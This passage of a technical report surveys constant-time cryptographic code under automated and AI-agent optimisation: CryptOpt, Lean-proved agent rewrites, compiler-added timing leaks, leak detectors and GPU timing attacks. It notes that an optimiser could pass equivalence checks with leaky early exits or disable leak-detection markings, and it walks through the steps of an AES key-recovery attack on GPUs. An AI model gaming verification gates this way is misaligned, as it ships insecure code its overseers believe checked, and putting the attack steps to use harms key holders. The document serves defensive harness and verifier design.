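3. It runs the old and new versions repeatedly on the target processor, mixed in random order, and compares their median times.
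4. It keeps the new version if it is at least as fast, and otherwise discards it.
5. It returns to step 2 until it has used up its budget of mutations.
6. It passes the final version to a checker, which tries to prove that the assembly computes the same function as the original program.

A search like this can get stuck in a poor region. Kuepper and colleagues therefore began each run with 20 random versions, gave each 1,000 mutations, and continued with only the best one for another 180,000. Optimising 18 functions took between 36 and 70 hours, depending on the machine.

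In the preprint, they compare the results with the C code that Fiat Cryptography generates for the same functions, compiled at the highest optimisation level. Across nine primes and eight processors from Intel and AMD, CryptOpt's code was on average 1.42 times as fast as GCC's and 1.19 times as fast as Clang's. The averages hide a wide range, as the figures for multiplication show:

| Arithmetic for | Speedup over GCC 11.3 | Speedup over Clang 14 |
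| --- | --- | --- |
| P-256 | 1.79 | 1.27 |
| secp256k1, Bitcoin's curve | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| Curve25519 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| P-521 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Curve448 | 0.95 | 1.02 |

The search did worst on some of the longest functions. Kuepper and colleagues suspect that one small change to a program of 500 or more instructions alters the running time too little to measure.

The gains over hand-written assembly were much smaller. With CryptOpt's arithmetic, a full curve multiplication in libsecp256k1, the library that Bitcoin uses, took 545,000 cycles, compared with 561,000 for the library's own assembly and 545,000 for its C version. In one of OpenSSL's implementations of Curve25519, CryptOpt's code was about 3% slower than the original.

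### Why the search has little room to create a leak

No sequence of these mutations can produce code like `equal_early`, because an early exit needs a branch and CryptOpt never inserts one. The mutations can change which values the program temporarily stores in memory, but the addresses are always at fixed distances from the start of the stack or of an input array. Kuepper and colleagues argue by induction that the output is constant-time, because the first version is constant-time and each change either preserves the branches and addresses or adds memory accesses that do not depend on secrets.

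This argument is informal. The Coq theorem covers the program's outputs, its effect on memory and the registers it has to restore, but not its timing. The checker still enforces much of the timing discipline as a side effect, because it handles only very simple assembly. It rejects every jump, can follow only addresses at fixed distances from a known starting point, and does not support division, the standard example of a variable-time instruction. An assembly file that passes must therefore take one path and touch the same addresses in every run.

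The checker doesn't depend on the random search. Kuepper and colleagues expect it to work with other ways of optimising, and designed it partly with hand-written assembly in mind. A language model could therefore submit assembly to the same checker, which would reject code with an early exit at the first jump. The checker doesn't cover hardware effects such as Hertzbleed, or any listed instruction whose time varies on a particular processor.

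Verification would usually be fast enough. Most of the functions took between 0.06 and about 3 seconds to verify, though the longest took more than five minutes. CryptOpt verifies only the final version, on the assumption that its mutations preserve the function. That assumption would not be safe for a language model's rewrites, so a harness would have to verify every candidate it rewards.

### Proofs of equal output do not cover timing

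CryptOpt can only rearrange a computation. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, let AI agents change the algorithm itself, as long as they prove that the result stays the same. The agents work in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Given a function f, the agent has to write a faster function f′ and a proof of

∀x, f(x) = f′(x)

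The existing function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. Lean's kernel, its small proof-checking core, verifies the proof in a fresh copy of the program. The harness also checks that the agent has not altered the original function, added assumptions or substituted different compiled code for the function in the proof. These precautions prevent the kind of trick that an impossible assumption would allow in ct-verif.

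The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found faster proved versions of 156 of the 189 short functions from the Verina benchmark. If the functions they failed to improve are counted as a speedup of 1, the geometric mean speedup was 1.85 and the median was 1.12. A few very large gains account for the difference. The largest, a factor of 128,292, came from replacing a summation loop with a formula.

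For a more realistic test, Ye and colleagues had agents translate 40 existing programs in C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. In 17 of these programs, other agents produced 92 proved rewrites, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.86 for the individual functions. The speedup for whole programs was smaller, at 1.12 over 51 scenarios, 47 of which became faster. The optimised Lean programs were still nearly seven times slower than the originals. The proofs also relate each rewrite only to the Lean translation, not to the original program, and the 40 translations passed 88% of the tests that the originals passed.

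None of these proofs concerns timing leaks. Ye and colleagues state that their proofs do not cover speed, and they don't discuss secret data. An agent could therefore prove that `equal_early` is equivalent to `equal_ct` and submit the early-exit version as a verified improvement.

Several accepted rewrites are of this kind. One function looks for an element that makes up more than half of a list. The original counts everything first, while the agent's version returns as soon as one count passes the halfway mark, which makes it 3.74 times faster. Another function, which computes powers of ten, became 9.29 times faster by returning immediately if the exponent is zero. Both are good optimisations for public data, but they would leak information through timing if the list or the exponent were secret.

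Ye and colleagues also describe a general method for such shortcuts. The agent writes a version g that is correct only when some condition P(x) holds, and the program uses g in that case and the original f otherwise. The combined function is provably equal to f, but it branches on P(x), so it can leak whether the condition holds for a secret x.

Lean could in principle express the missing requirement. Ye and colleagues point to work in which a function returns its result together with a cost, under a stated cost model, and suggest using this to prove that a rewrite is cheaper. A timing requirement would be a different theorem about the same cost:

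∀p, s₁, s₂: cost(f′, p, s₁) = cost(f′, p, s₂)

Here p is the public input and s₁ and s₂ are two secrets. If the cost is the number of byte comparisons, `equal_early` fails this test. But the theorem would cover only the total cost, so a program could satisfy it and still read from addresses that depend on a secret. The compiler and runtime would also have to conform to the cost model. This would be hard to ensure in Lean, because its integers have no size limit and take longer to process as they grow.

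### What the restriction costs an optimiser

An equality proof shows that the output is unchanged but doesn't cover timing, and a type checker does the reverse, so code that handles secrets needs both. Requiring both rules out some of the most productive optimisations. Ye and colleagues sort the rewrites in their translated programs into three patterns: better algorithms, more efficient data representations, and changes in the order of evaluation so that common inputs take a shortcut. With secret data, code can't use the shortcuts or some of the better algorithms, such as finding duplicates with a hash table, because an entry's position in the table depends on its value. Code can still reserve a buffer of the right size in advance if that size is public.

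How much freedom an optimiser keeps depends on where the restriction applies. CryptOpt restricts the search itself, which rules out any change of algorithm. An optimiser writing Jasmin can try any algorithm, as long as the result passes the checker. For example, it could write a modular exponentiation that processes four bits of the key at a time, using a table of 16 precomputed powers, which CryptOpt's mutations could never find. Each group of four bits then takes four squarings and one multiplication, or 1.25 operations per bit, compared with an average of 1.5 for the simple method that leaks the key. A type checker would accept the program, which keeps the table lookup safe by reading all 16 entries and masking out 15. This takes little time compared with multiplying 2,048-bit numbers.

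Such rules are restrictive, but they have proved practical for this kind of code. According to Kuepper and colleagues, all major web browsers use arithmetic generated by Fiat Cryptography. But the generated functions are small, between 57 and 1,253 instructions in CryptOpt's versions, and the checker could not yet handle the fastest variant for Bitcoin's curve, so that variant has no proof. The proof also doesn't cover the loop that calls these functions once for every few bits of the key, and a secret-dependent branch there would expose the key however carefully the arithmetic was written.

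Most software that handles secrets does work other than cryptographic arithmetic. A web server that checks API keys could have the comparison written in a restricted language and the rest of its code left to an unrestricted optimiser. Someone would then have to decide which functions need the restricted language, and some are easy to miss, such as the base64 routines that exposed private keys while a server was loading them.

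## What compilers and cryptographic libraries show when the tools are run on them

Most programmers who handle secrets write constant-time code in C or C++, rather than Jasmin or FaCT, and compile it with GCC or Clang. Like an AI optimiser, these compilers may rewrite a program in any way that preserves its output, and they are meant to produce fast code. Running time does not count as part of the output, and neither compiler lets programmers mark data as secret. The compilers' record therefore shows how optimising for speed affects constant-time code.

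### How GCC adds an early exit

René Meusel helps maintain Botan, a cryptographic library. Meusel (2026), in *Trust the Math, Fear the Compiler*, compares two passwords with a loop that has no early exit. In C, its core looks like this:

```c
bool match = true;
for (size_t k = 0; k < n; k++)
    match = match && (secret[k] == guess[k]);
return match;
```

At optimisation level `-O3`, GCC 15.2 compiles the loop to these instructions:

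```
.loop:
    test  cl, cl                 ; is match still true?
    je    .way_out               ; if not, leave the loop
    movzx ecx, BYTE PTR [rdx]    ; load a byte of one password
    cmp   BYTE PTR [rax], cl     ; compare it with the other password
    sete  cl                     ; match = 1 if equal, otherwise 0
```

GCC makes the same change to `equal_ct` if the programmer leaves out `volatile`. The compiled function leaks in the same way as `equal_early`.

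The early exit comes partly from the source code. In C and C++, `&&` is a kind of branch, because it skips its right-hand side when the left is false. Meusel's next version avoids `&&` by turning each comparison into a mask of all ones or all zeros. GCC then adds no early exit, but its output shows that it still treats the mask as a yes-or-no value and simplifies the arithmetic accordingly. To prevent this, Meusel passes the values through an empty piece of inline assembly, which GCC cannot analyse. The resulting code is much harder to read and maintain than the original loop.

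### Leaks in 44,604 compiled targets

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how often compilers add leaks to real libraries. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries, including OpenSSL, BoringSSL and libsodium, for six processor architectures. They used nine versions of GCC and versions 5 to 18 of LLVM, at up to seven optimisation levels. This produced 6,608 binaries, each with up to 11 algorithms to test, for a total of 44,604 targets.

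For each target, an emulator ran the code eight times and recorded the branches taken and memory addresses accessed. The researchers replaced all random numbers with fixed values, so any difference between runs with different keys had to come from the key. They then used a hand-made list to remove leaks that were already in the source code and attributed the rest to the compiler.

About 85% of the tests finished. Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled, 469 (8.2%) had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 378 (6.6%) had at least one memory address that did. The leaks were in the libraries BearSSL, BoringSSL, Botan, libsodium and HACL\*. The source code of HACL\* comes with a formal proof that it has no such leaks. The total of 15,270 reported leaks is less informative because the same pattern can appear many times in one binary.

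These figures probably understate the problem, because eight runs can miss rare paths, the fixed random numbers hide some leaks, and the tool does not check for variable-time instructions. But the hand-made list could also have missed some leaks in the source code, which would make the figures too high. Schneider and colleagues checked many of the reports by hand and found no false positives, but they did not test whether an attacker could exploit the leaks.

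The leaks came from three kinds of rewriting:

- **Replacing masks.** HACL\* uses a mask to choose between two numbers according to a secret condition. On RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors, LLVM 13 to 15 replaced the mask with branches at every optimisation level except `-O0`, which turns optimisation off. On 32-bit ARM, some builds instead calculated the address of the chosen number and loaded only that one.
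- **Skipping work.** Botan's code for the AES-GCM cipher combines two values with an exclusive or. On RISC-V, LLVM 15 added a branch that skips this step when one of the values is zero. Schneider and colleagues think the branch makes the code slower, so it leaks without any gain in speed.
- **Splitting conditions.** BoringSSL combines several secret conditions into one before branching. Some versions of LLVM split this into two branches, which reveals which part of the condition was false.

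Leaks were less common on x86-64 and ARM than on MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86. They became more common with LLVM 12, which replaced masks more aggressively. Turning optimisation off reduced the number of leaks but did not eliminate them. BoringSSL, for example, contained an `if` statement that its developers expected the compiler to remove, but at `-O0` it stayed in the binary.

Small, harmless-looking changes to the source can also lead compilers to add leaks. Schneider and colleagues looked at a widely used implementation of Poly1305, a message authentication code, that had shown no leaks with any compiler. When they made changes such as moving part of the mask calculation into its own function, the compilers added leaks. An optimiser makes changes like these all the time, so it could introduce a leak without writing any branch that depends on a secret.

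### From a mask to a branch in Clang

Geimer and Maurice looked for the optimisation steps responsible. They compiled the same code with older and newer compilers (LLVM 12 and 18, GCC 9 and 13), ran each binary on 16 random secrets, and compared the source lines where leaks appeared. One new leak was in BearSSL's code for RSA, which uses a mask to read one entry from a table without revealing which one. In simplified form:

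```c
for (u = 1; u < entries; u++) {
    mask = -(uint32_t)(u == bits);    /* all ones for the right entry */
    for (v = 1; v < len; v++)
        out[v] |= mask & table[u][v];
}
```

Here `bits` is a group of secret key bits. Clang 18 can turn this into leaky code in several ways:

1. It first replaces the mask with a `select`, LLVM's instruction for choosing between two values. This is still safe, because x86-64 processors have a conditional-move instruction that does the same thing without branching.
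2. A step called loop unswitching sees that the choice stays the same throughout the inner loop. It moves the choice outside as a branch, so the program skips the inner loop for every entry except the right one.
3. With loop unswitching disabled, vectorisation rewrites the inner loop to process four numbers at once. Clang then turns the `select` into a branch, because x86 has no conditional move for groups of numbers.
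4. With vectorisation disabled too, a later step replaces the conditional move with a branch because it estimates that this will be faster.

Geimer and Maurice had to disable all three later steps to get constant-time code. But disabling an optimisation can also create a leak. In a similar function in BearSSL's ECDSA code, with loop unswitching already off, loop unrolling caused Clang to restore the original mask. When they disabled unrolling, the leak came back.

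GCC usually leaves masks unchanged. The leaks it added were in code that uses C's conditional operator, `a ? b : c`, which GCC treats as a branch and normally converts to a conditional move later. Some optimisations change the branch so much that this conversion no longer works.

Geimer and Maurice recommend the following flags:

| Compiler | Optimisation to disable | Flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clang | Turning conditional moves into branches | `-mllvm --x86-cmov-converter=false` and `-mllvm --disable-cgp-select2branch=true` |
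| Clang | Loop unswitching | `-mllvm --unswitch-threshold=1` |
| Clang | Loop vectorisation | `-fno-vectorize` |
| GCC | Loop unswitching | `-fno-unswitch-loops` |
| GCC | Jump threading | `-fno-thread-jumps` |
| GCC | Path splitting | `-fno-split-paths` |

In Geimer and Maurice's benchmarks, the flags removed every leak that the compilers had added to constant-time source code. With Clang, BearSSL became 3.3% slower on average. Keeping vectorisation on reduced this to 0.8% but left the RSA leak in place. The average slowdown for MbedTLS with Clang, and for both libraries with GCC, was between 0.4% and 1.2%. Geimer and Maurice call the slowdown negligible, but the effect on individual operations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points around the 3.3% average.

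An optimiser's harness could use these flags for both the baseline and the candidate, so that much of the slowdown cancels out when the speedup is calculated. It would still need a leak test, because Geimer and Maurice looked at a limited set of programs and warn that other optimisations may also cause leaks.

### When the source and the binary disagree

Compilers can also remove leaks. Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz tested code with GCC, Clang and several other compilers in *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (Financial Cryptography 2025). Their pipeline runs dudect first, then slower methods: comparing execution traces, tracking secret data as the program runs, and symbolic execution. It counts code as leaky if any method finds a leak, and as clean only if symbolic execution finishes without finding one. The average test took 27 seconds.

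Leaks appeared in 1,845 of 12,917 test cases, affecting 93 of 127 algorithms. Some of these leaks came from the algorithms themselves, many of which look up table entries at secret positions. Of 28 implementations of lightweight ciphers, 16 leaked with every compiler, 11 leaked only with some compilers or settings, and one never leaked, though it triggered one false alarm.

Gerlach and colleagues also tested small building blocks for constant-time code. In 33% of the samples, C code that looked constant-time produced a leaky binary. Of the samples that leaked in C, 56% produced a clean binary. A gate that checked only the source code would therefore miss some leaks and raise false alarms.

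Build options can matter as much as the compiler. Gerlach and colleagues found that when OpenSSL is built with the `no-asm` option, which leaves out its assembly code, its AES cipher accesses memory at addresses that depend on the key. OpenSSL mentions this only in the changelog for one version. Several projects used the option, including the web server nginx and the wallet software for the cryptocurrency Monero. Monero stopped using it after the researchers reported the problem.

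A leak test therefore has to run on the final binary, built with the same compiler version, flags and libraries as the code that people will use. A result for an x86-64 build is weak evidence about a RISC-V build of the same source. If users receive the optimiser's output as source code and compile it themselves, they need to repeat the test on their own build and after every compiler upgrade.

### A constant-time choice for LLVM

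Instead of disabling optimisations for a whole program, a compiler could protect specific operations. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code*, published in December 2025, proposes a new function for this, `__builtin_ct_select`. It takes a condition and two values, and returns one of the values without branching. The inner line of the BearSSL example would become:

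```c
out[v] |= __builtin_ct_select(u == bits, table[u][v], 0u);
```

Clang translates the call into a special instruction in LLVM's intermediate language, which the optimisation steps must leave intact. After those steps, LLVM turns it into a conditional move on x86-64 and the equivalent on 64-bit ARM. On 32-bit x86, 32-bit ARM and other processors, LLVM generates mask arithmetic instead.

The change was still under review when Trail of Bits described it, and the company said only that a future LLVM release would include it. It is unclear whether LLVM's developers have merged it since. They never merged a similar proposal from 2018, and Geimer and Maurice quote a reply to such requests that recommends using inline assembly instead. Anyone building a harness can check whether their version of Clang supports the function by compiling a short program that calls it.

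Trail of Bits reports that, in early tests at ETH Zürich, the function preserved constant-time behaviour at every optimisation level and had little effect on speed, but gives no detailed figures. The function protects only the choices a programmer uses it for. An optimiser could replace the call with an ordinary `if`, so the harness would still have to check the binary.

### TIMECOP: treating secrets as uninitialised memory

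One cheap way to check a binary uses Valgrind, a common tool for finding memory errors. Valgrind runs a compiled program and warns if its behaviour depends on memory that the program never initialised. Adam Langley realised that the same check can find timing leaks, and released a tool based on it, ctgrind. TIMECOP applies his method to collections of cryptographic code. It works as follows:

1. The test harness marks the secret as uninitialised. The actual value stays in memory, so the program still runs normally.
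2. As the program runs, Valgrind extends the marking to anything calculated from the secret, as CT-Prover's taint analysis does without running the program.
3. Valgrind gives a warning whenever a branch condition or memory address depends on marked data, and shows where in the code this happens.
4. The harness removes the marking from values that may become public, such as the final result of a password check.

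A single run on `equal_early` triggers a warning, even if the first byte of the guess is wrong, because the first comparison already depends on the secret. Meusel uses the method to check a password comparison, and Botan's developers run it in their nightly tests.

TIMECOP follows only the path the program takes during the run, so it misses leaks in code the run doesn't reach. As with ct-verif, a harness would also have to reject candidates that contain the tool's commands, since one of them removes the marking from secret data.

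### Four tools on the same signature schemes

Adjonyo and colleagues ran TIMECOP, Binsec/Rel2 (a newer version of Binsec/Rel), dudect and RTLF on 302 versions of 15 signature schemes from the US standards competition, treating the private key as the only secret. The table shows their results for the 13 second-round schemes that they could analyse. For TIMECOP and Binsec/Rel2, it gives the number of places in the source code with at least one alert. For dudect and RTLF, which cannot locate leaks, it gives the total number of alerts.

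| Scheme | TIMECOP (places) | Binsec/Rel2 (places) | dudect (alerts) | RTLF (alerts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CROSS | 15 | 2 | 9 | 17 |
| HAWK | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| LESS | 41 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MAYO | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirath | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| MQOM | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PERK | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| QR-UOV | 6 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| RYDE | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| SDitH | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SNOVA | 26 | 7 | 8 | 31 |
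| SQIsign | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UOV | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

TIMECOP flagged all 13 schemes, Binsec/Rel2 and RTLF each flagged eight, and dudect flagged three. The dudect and RTLF counts are uncertain because the paper's list of individual runs contradicts them for several schemes. For example, the list shows RTLF alerts for HAWK, but the totals show none.

Many of TIMECOP's alerts were false alarms. Adjonyo and colleagues checked 76 of them by hand and found that in 67% the branch or address did not actually depend on the secret. One example from RYDE works like this:

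```c
acc = secret | 1;
if (acc == 0) rank = 0; else rank = 1;
```

The first line makes `acc` odd, so it can never be zero and the program always takes the same branch. TIMECOP still reports the branch because `acc` comes from the secret. The researchers and RYDE's developers took the alert for a real leak until Binsec/Rel2 showed that it was not. Other false alarms came from private keys that include public data, because TIMECOP marked the whole key as secret.

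None of the 24 Binsec/Rel2 alerts that the researchers checked was false, but the tool never finished analysing a scheme. It ran out of memory or reached its 30-minute limit, often while waiting for its logic solver. The researchers had also simplified the analysis by treating only one byte of the key as secret. A run with no alerts was therefore inconclusive. TIMECOP ran each program to the end, and the alerts they checked included 13 real violations in code that Binsec/Rel2 had not reached.

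Binsec/Rel2 flagged more places in MAYO than TIMECOP did because it checked whether secrets affected the operands of multiplications and divisions, which TIMECOP's configuration did not. MAYO's developers considered the multiplication leaks impossible to exploit.

The statistical tests did worst on leaks through memory addresses. The developers of LESS and Mirath fixed code that used secret values as positions in an array or table. dudect raised no alerts for either scheme, so a gate based only on dudect would have accepted both before the fixes. RTLF raised three alerts across 19 versions of the two schemes, few enough to be false alarms with α at 0.09. Gerlach and colleagues explain that such leaks are hard to time because a small table usually stays in the cache, so every lookup takes about the same time, although cache attacks still work.

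After removing the false alarms they had found, Adjonyo and colleagues reported 26 issues to the schemes' developers. The developers fixed five and acknowledged ten others without fixing them. They rejected nine, mostly because the alerts came from rejection sampling, and had not replied about two. A gate that used the tools without this human review would have been much stricter, and one that used only TIMECOP would have given no reward to any of the 13 schemes.

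### DALC-CT: counting instructions

DALC-CT, the instruction-counting tool by Njungle and colleagues, also uses Valgrind but avoids the kind of false alarm seen with RYDE because it compares actual runs. It sorts instructions into 13 classes, such as integer loads and simple arithmetic, and reports a leak if any count changes with the secret. One test compared the password "secret" with itself and with "secure". The early-exit version, compiled by GCC without optimisation, executed 242 loads for the first comparison and 153 for the second. The constant-time version executed 259 loads both times.

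DALC-CT gave the right answer on all 22 examples in the evaluation and never needed more than five runs to find a leak. But the examples were small and well known, and DALC-CT counts instructions, which misses many leaks. The ARM version of the HACL\* function runs the same five instructions whichever number it loads, so DALC-CT would find no difference. It could also miss the leak in simple modular exponentiation if all the test keys had the same number of 1 bits, because the program would then do the same multiplications in a different order. Njungle and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover cache effects and suggest combining it with statistical tests.

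### Why developers rarely use these tools

According to Gerlach and colleagues, a 2022 survey by Jancar and others found that most of the cryptographic library developers it covered either did not know about tools for finding timing leaks or did not use them. Adjonyo and colleagues cite poor usability as a major reason. Developers struggle to write the configuration files, the reports are hard to interpret, and some tools are too slow for real cryptographic code. Schneider and colleagues add that most libraries have no system for testing every new version on many compilers and processors.

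Some of these problems are easier to solve in an optimiser's harness. Adjonyo and colleagues could generate the configuration files automatically because every scheme in the competition had to provide the same signing function. An optimiser's candidates for one task also have the same inputs and outputs, so one configuration can work for thousands of them.

Declassification is harder to automate. Adjonyo and colleagues had to investigate many alerts by hand because none of the schemes they analysed had clear documentation of where in the code a value stops being secret. Before training an optimiser, someone who understands the algorithm would have to specify these points.

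## Timing leaks in GPU kernels

Many optimisers write kernels for graphics processors (GPUs), but the tools described so far analyse code for ordinary processors. A GPU runs threads in groups, and the time one thread takes depends on what the others in its group are doing. Secrets can therefore affect running time in additional ways.

### How a GPU merges memory requests

NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. The active threads in a warp execute the same instruction together, each on its own data, so one load instruction can access 32 different addresses. *RCoal* (Kadam, Zhang and Jog) explains that, to save memory bandwidth, the GPU merges requests that fall in the same cache line. The time a load takes therefore depends on how many different cache lines the warp reads.

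Suppose a kernel encrypts 32 blocks of data with AES, one per thread. In the last round, each thread looks up entries in a 1-kilobyte table at positions that depend on the key. Karimi, Fei and Kaeli (2020), in *Hardware/Software Obfuscation against Timing Side-channel Attack on a GPU*, simulate a GPU on which this table spans 16 lines. If all 32 threads look up the same entry, they touch one line. If the positions are random, the chance that no thread touches a given line is (15/16)³², or about 13%, so the average number of lines touched is

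16 × (1 − (15/16)³²) ≈ 14.0

The number varies around 14 from one encryption to the next, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. An attacker looks for this small variation.

Each lookup breaks the second rule of constant-time code. Gerlach and colleagues found such leaks hard to time on ordinary processors, but merging makes them visible in the kernel's total running time.

### Recovering AES keys from GPU timings

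Jiang, Fei and Kaeli first described an attack that uses this effect in 2016. It works as follows:

1. The attacker sends many random messages to a server that encrypts them on a GPU, and records each encrypted message and the time it took.
2. The attacker guesses one byte, k, of the key that AES uses in its last round. With the matching byte c of a thread's output, this gives the table position that the thread looked up: t = T⁻¹[c ⊕ k], where T⁻¹ reverses the table lookup.
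3. From the positions for all 32 threads, the attacker counts how many lines the warp would have touched.
4. The attacker does this for all 256 values of k and correlates the predicted counts with the measured times. Only the right guess predicts the real counts, so it should have the highest correlation.
5. The attacker repeats this for the other 15 bytes and works back from the last-round key to the original one.

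This takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas trying every key would take up to 2¹²⁸.

*A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) reports that a timing attack on AES recovered a full key in 30 minutes. When the attackers timed the messages to and from the server instead of the kernel, they at first recovered only 10 of the 16 bytes. They recovered the rest by taking more measurements and reducing some of the noise. In the simulation by Karimi and colleagues, the attack needed about 500,000 timings. *Side-Channel Timing Attack of RSA on a GPU* (Luo, Fei and Kaeli, 2019) describes a timing attack on RSA as well.

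Counting lines is no longer enough to recover a key on recent GPUs, whose caches divide each line into smaller sectors. But Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, found two other effects that still reveal AES keys on three NVIDIA GPUs, the V100, A100 and H100:

- **Bank conflicts.** The cache stores its data in 32 banks. If threads need different words from the same bank, the GPU reads them one after another.
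- **Tag lookups.** Before reading a line, the GPU checks whether it is in the cache. Four units do this, each handling one line per cycle, and a line's address determines which unit handles it.

On the A100 and H100, a 4-byte load that finds all its data in the cache takes this many cycles:

32 + (T − 1) + 2(B − 1)

Here T is the number of lines that the busiest lookup unit must check, and B is the number of different words that the threads need from the busiest bank. If all the threads read the same word, the load takes 32 cycles. In the worst case, with 32 lines in one unit and 32 words in one bank, it takes 125 cycles.

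Han and Talbot recovered the full AES key on an H100 from bank conflicts, using the standard table and 25 million samples. To isolate the effect of tag lookups, they then stored 32 copies of the table, one per bank, so that each thread had its own bank and there were no bank conflicts. They still recovered the key, with only one million samples. Programmers use the same layout in another part of GPU memory to make AES faster. An optimiser seeking speed could therefore remove one timing leak and leave another that is easier to exploit.

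Both attacks used timings taken inside the kernel, with empty caches at the start. An attacker who can only time the server's replies would need more samples.

### Countermeasures and their measured cost

Kadam et al. and Karimi et al. proposed ways to weaken the link between table positions and time, and both measured the effect on speed in simulators. The first two rows of the table are from Kadam et al. and the rest are from Karimi et al.

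| Countermeasure | Increase in samples needed | Effect on speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn merging off | The attack failed | Up to 178% slower |
| Merge requests within random groups of threads | 24 to 961 times | 5% to 28% slower |
| Merge over random widths and share the tracking of cache misses | Up to 1,433 times | 3% slower or 7% faster |
| Shuffle the table after every encryption | 178 times | 2% slower |
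| Shuffle the table every 1,000 encryptions | 68 times | No detectable loss |

Karimi and colleagues give both speeds in the third row for the 1,433-fold improvement, so it is unclear whether that design costs anything.

The first three countermeasures require different hardware. Shuffling the table works in software, but the addresses still depend on the secret, so a verifier would reject the code. An optimiser would also have a small incentive to remove a shuffle that slowed the code by 2%, because the output would stay the same.

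In a constant-time version, each thread would read all 256 entries. If the threads go through the table in the same order, they all read the same entry at once and touch one line. But each lookup then takes 256 loads instead of one.

### Divergent branches

When threads in a warp take different paths at a branch, the GPU runs both paths, one after the other, and switches off the threads that are not on the path being run. This is called divergence. Suppose one path takes 10 units of time and the other takes 100. The warp takes 10 units if every thread follows the short path, 100 if every thread follows the long one, and 110 if the threads split. If each thread's path depends on a secret, the running time reveals whether the secrets led all the threads down the same path.

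An early exit still leaks timing when threads in a warp diverge. If a warp runs `equal_early` on 32 guesses at once, it continues until the last thread has found a mismatch. With random guesses at a 16-byte secret, this takes about 1.12 comparisons on average, compared with 16 for `equal_ct`. The early exit is still about 14 times faster, so the optimiser has nearly the same incentive to use it as on an ordinary processor. An attacker who controls all 32 guesses can make 31 of them wrong in the first byte and time the remaining one.

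A compiler can replace a short branch with predication, in which every thread follows the same path but some instructions are disabled for some threads. A disabled load sends no memory request, so the number of cache lines accessed can still depend on the secret.

### What a timing test would need

Leak detectors for GPU code already exist, including Owl, presented at the DSN conference in 2024. The rest of this section covers only how tools for CPUs would have to change, so it is an incomplete account of what is available for GPUs.

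A timing test has to separate a kernel's running time from its launch time. A launch typically takes several microseconds, or thousands of clock cycles, whereas one extra bank conflict adds two cycles. A constant launch time would cancel out when the test compares two input classes, but a varying one adds noise. The incomplete key recovery from message timings shows how much this noise can matter. A harness can avoid most of it by reading the GPU's cycle counter inside the kernel, as Han and Talbot did.

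Counting cycles also reduces the effect of changes in clock frequency, except when data comes from outside the cache, because a GPU's memory has its own clock. In the GPU that Kadam and colleagues simulated, the cores ran at 1,400 MHz and the memory at 924 MHz. If only the cores speed up, the same memory access takes more core cycles. A harness should therefore hold both frequencies constant. This is an inference from how the clocks work, not a finding from the GPU experiments.

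Other programs on the same GPU can distort timings. Under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets several processes share a GPU, Han and Talbot used a single warp in one process to slow another process's matrix multiplication by up to 750 times on an A100. Multi-Instance GPU, which gives each user separate processor cores, prevented this slowdown. In *MEMORY DISORDER*, Siddens, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) detected one process's activity from another on GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. A harness that times several candidates at once on one GPU could cause the same kind of interference, so it should test them one at a time.

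Poorly chosen input classes can also hide a leak. Suppose a test encrypts random messages in both classes, with a fixed key in one and random keys in the other. Random messages give random table positions whatever the key, so the warp touches about 14 lines per lookup in both classes. The test would find nothing, even though the attack described above could recover the key. A better test uses the same key throughout and compares 32 identical messages with 32 random ones. Each lookup then touches one line in the first class and about 14 in the second.

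### What a verifier would need

A verifier's leakage model has to account for merged requests, bank conflicts and tag lookups. The simplest approach is to assume the attacker sees every address every thread uses. All three effects depend only on those addresses, so if the addresses don't depend on secrets, neither do the effects. Han and Talbot's formula supports this for loads from the cache on two GPUs. Extending this claim to other loads and GPUs is an inference.

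The model must also include shared memory, a small on-chip memory that threads use to exchange data. Mittal and colleagues describe a second attack by Jiang, Fei and Kaeli that recovered a full AES key from bank conflicts in that memory.

This model would reject some code with no known timing leak. For example, it would reject code in which 32 threads read 32 consecutive words of one line in a secret order, although the formula gives 32 cycles for every order. A verifier could accept such code by using the formula as its leakage model, but it would need a different model for each GPU. The H100 assigns lines to its lookup units differently from the A100, and the formula does not cover the V100's loads from main memory.

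ct-verif's product programs compare two runs of one thread, whereas a GPU verifier would have to follow secrets between threads. Threads can exchange data through shared memory or through operations that involve the whole warp, such as a vote on whether a condition holds for every thread. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Gerrymandering the Warp*, points out that the result of such an operation depends on which threads take part as well as on their values. That work is about corrupted decisions, but a verifier for timing leaks would need to track the same information.

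The verifier would also need to read the code that the GPU runs. NVIDIA's compiler first produces an intermediate language called PTX and then machine code called SASS. A check on PTX could miss leaks introduced when PTX is compiled to SASS, just as a check on LLVM code can miss leaks introduced later. But Mittal and colleagues note that SASS is closed and the hardware poorly documented. Han and Talbot edited SASS with an unofficial tool, which they had to extend for the H100. They added only the instructions their experiments used, so a general verifier would need support for the rest.

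### Type rules for thread identifiers

Threads in a kernel run the same program and use their identifiers to choose which data to work on. An identifier differs between threads but does not depend on a secret, so a type system can label it public. Suppose `msg` and `pad` contain secrets:

```c
t = threadIdx.x;               /* this thread's identifier */
out[t] = msg[t] ^ pad[t];      /* accept: the index is public */
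out[t] = table[msg[t]];        /* reject: the index is secret */
```

A branch such as `if (t < 16)` would also pass, because it makes the warp diverge in the same way for every secret. The result of a vote on secret values would have to be treated as secret in every thread, because the vote can pass information from one thread to the others.

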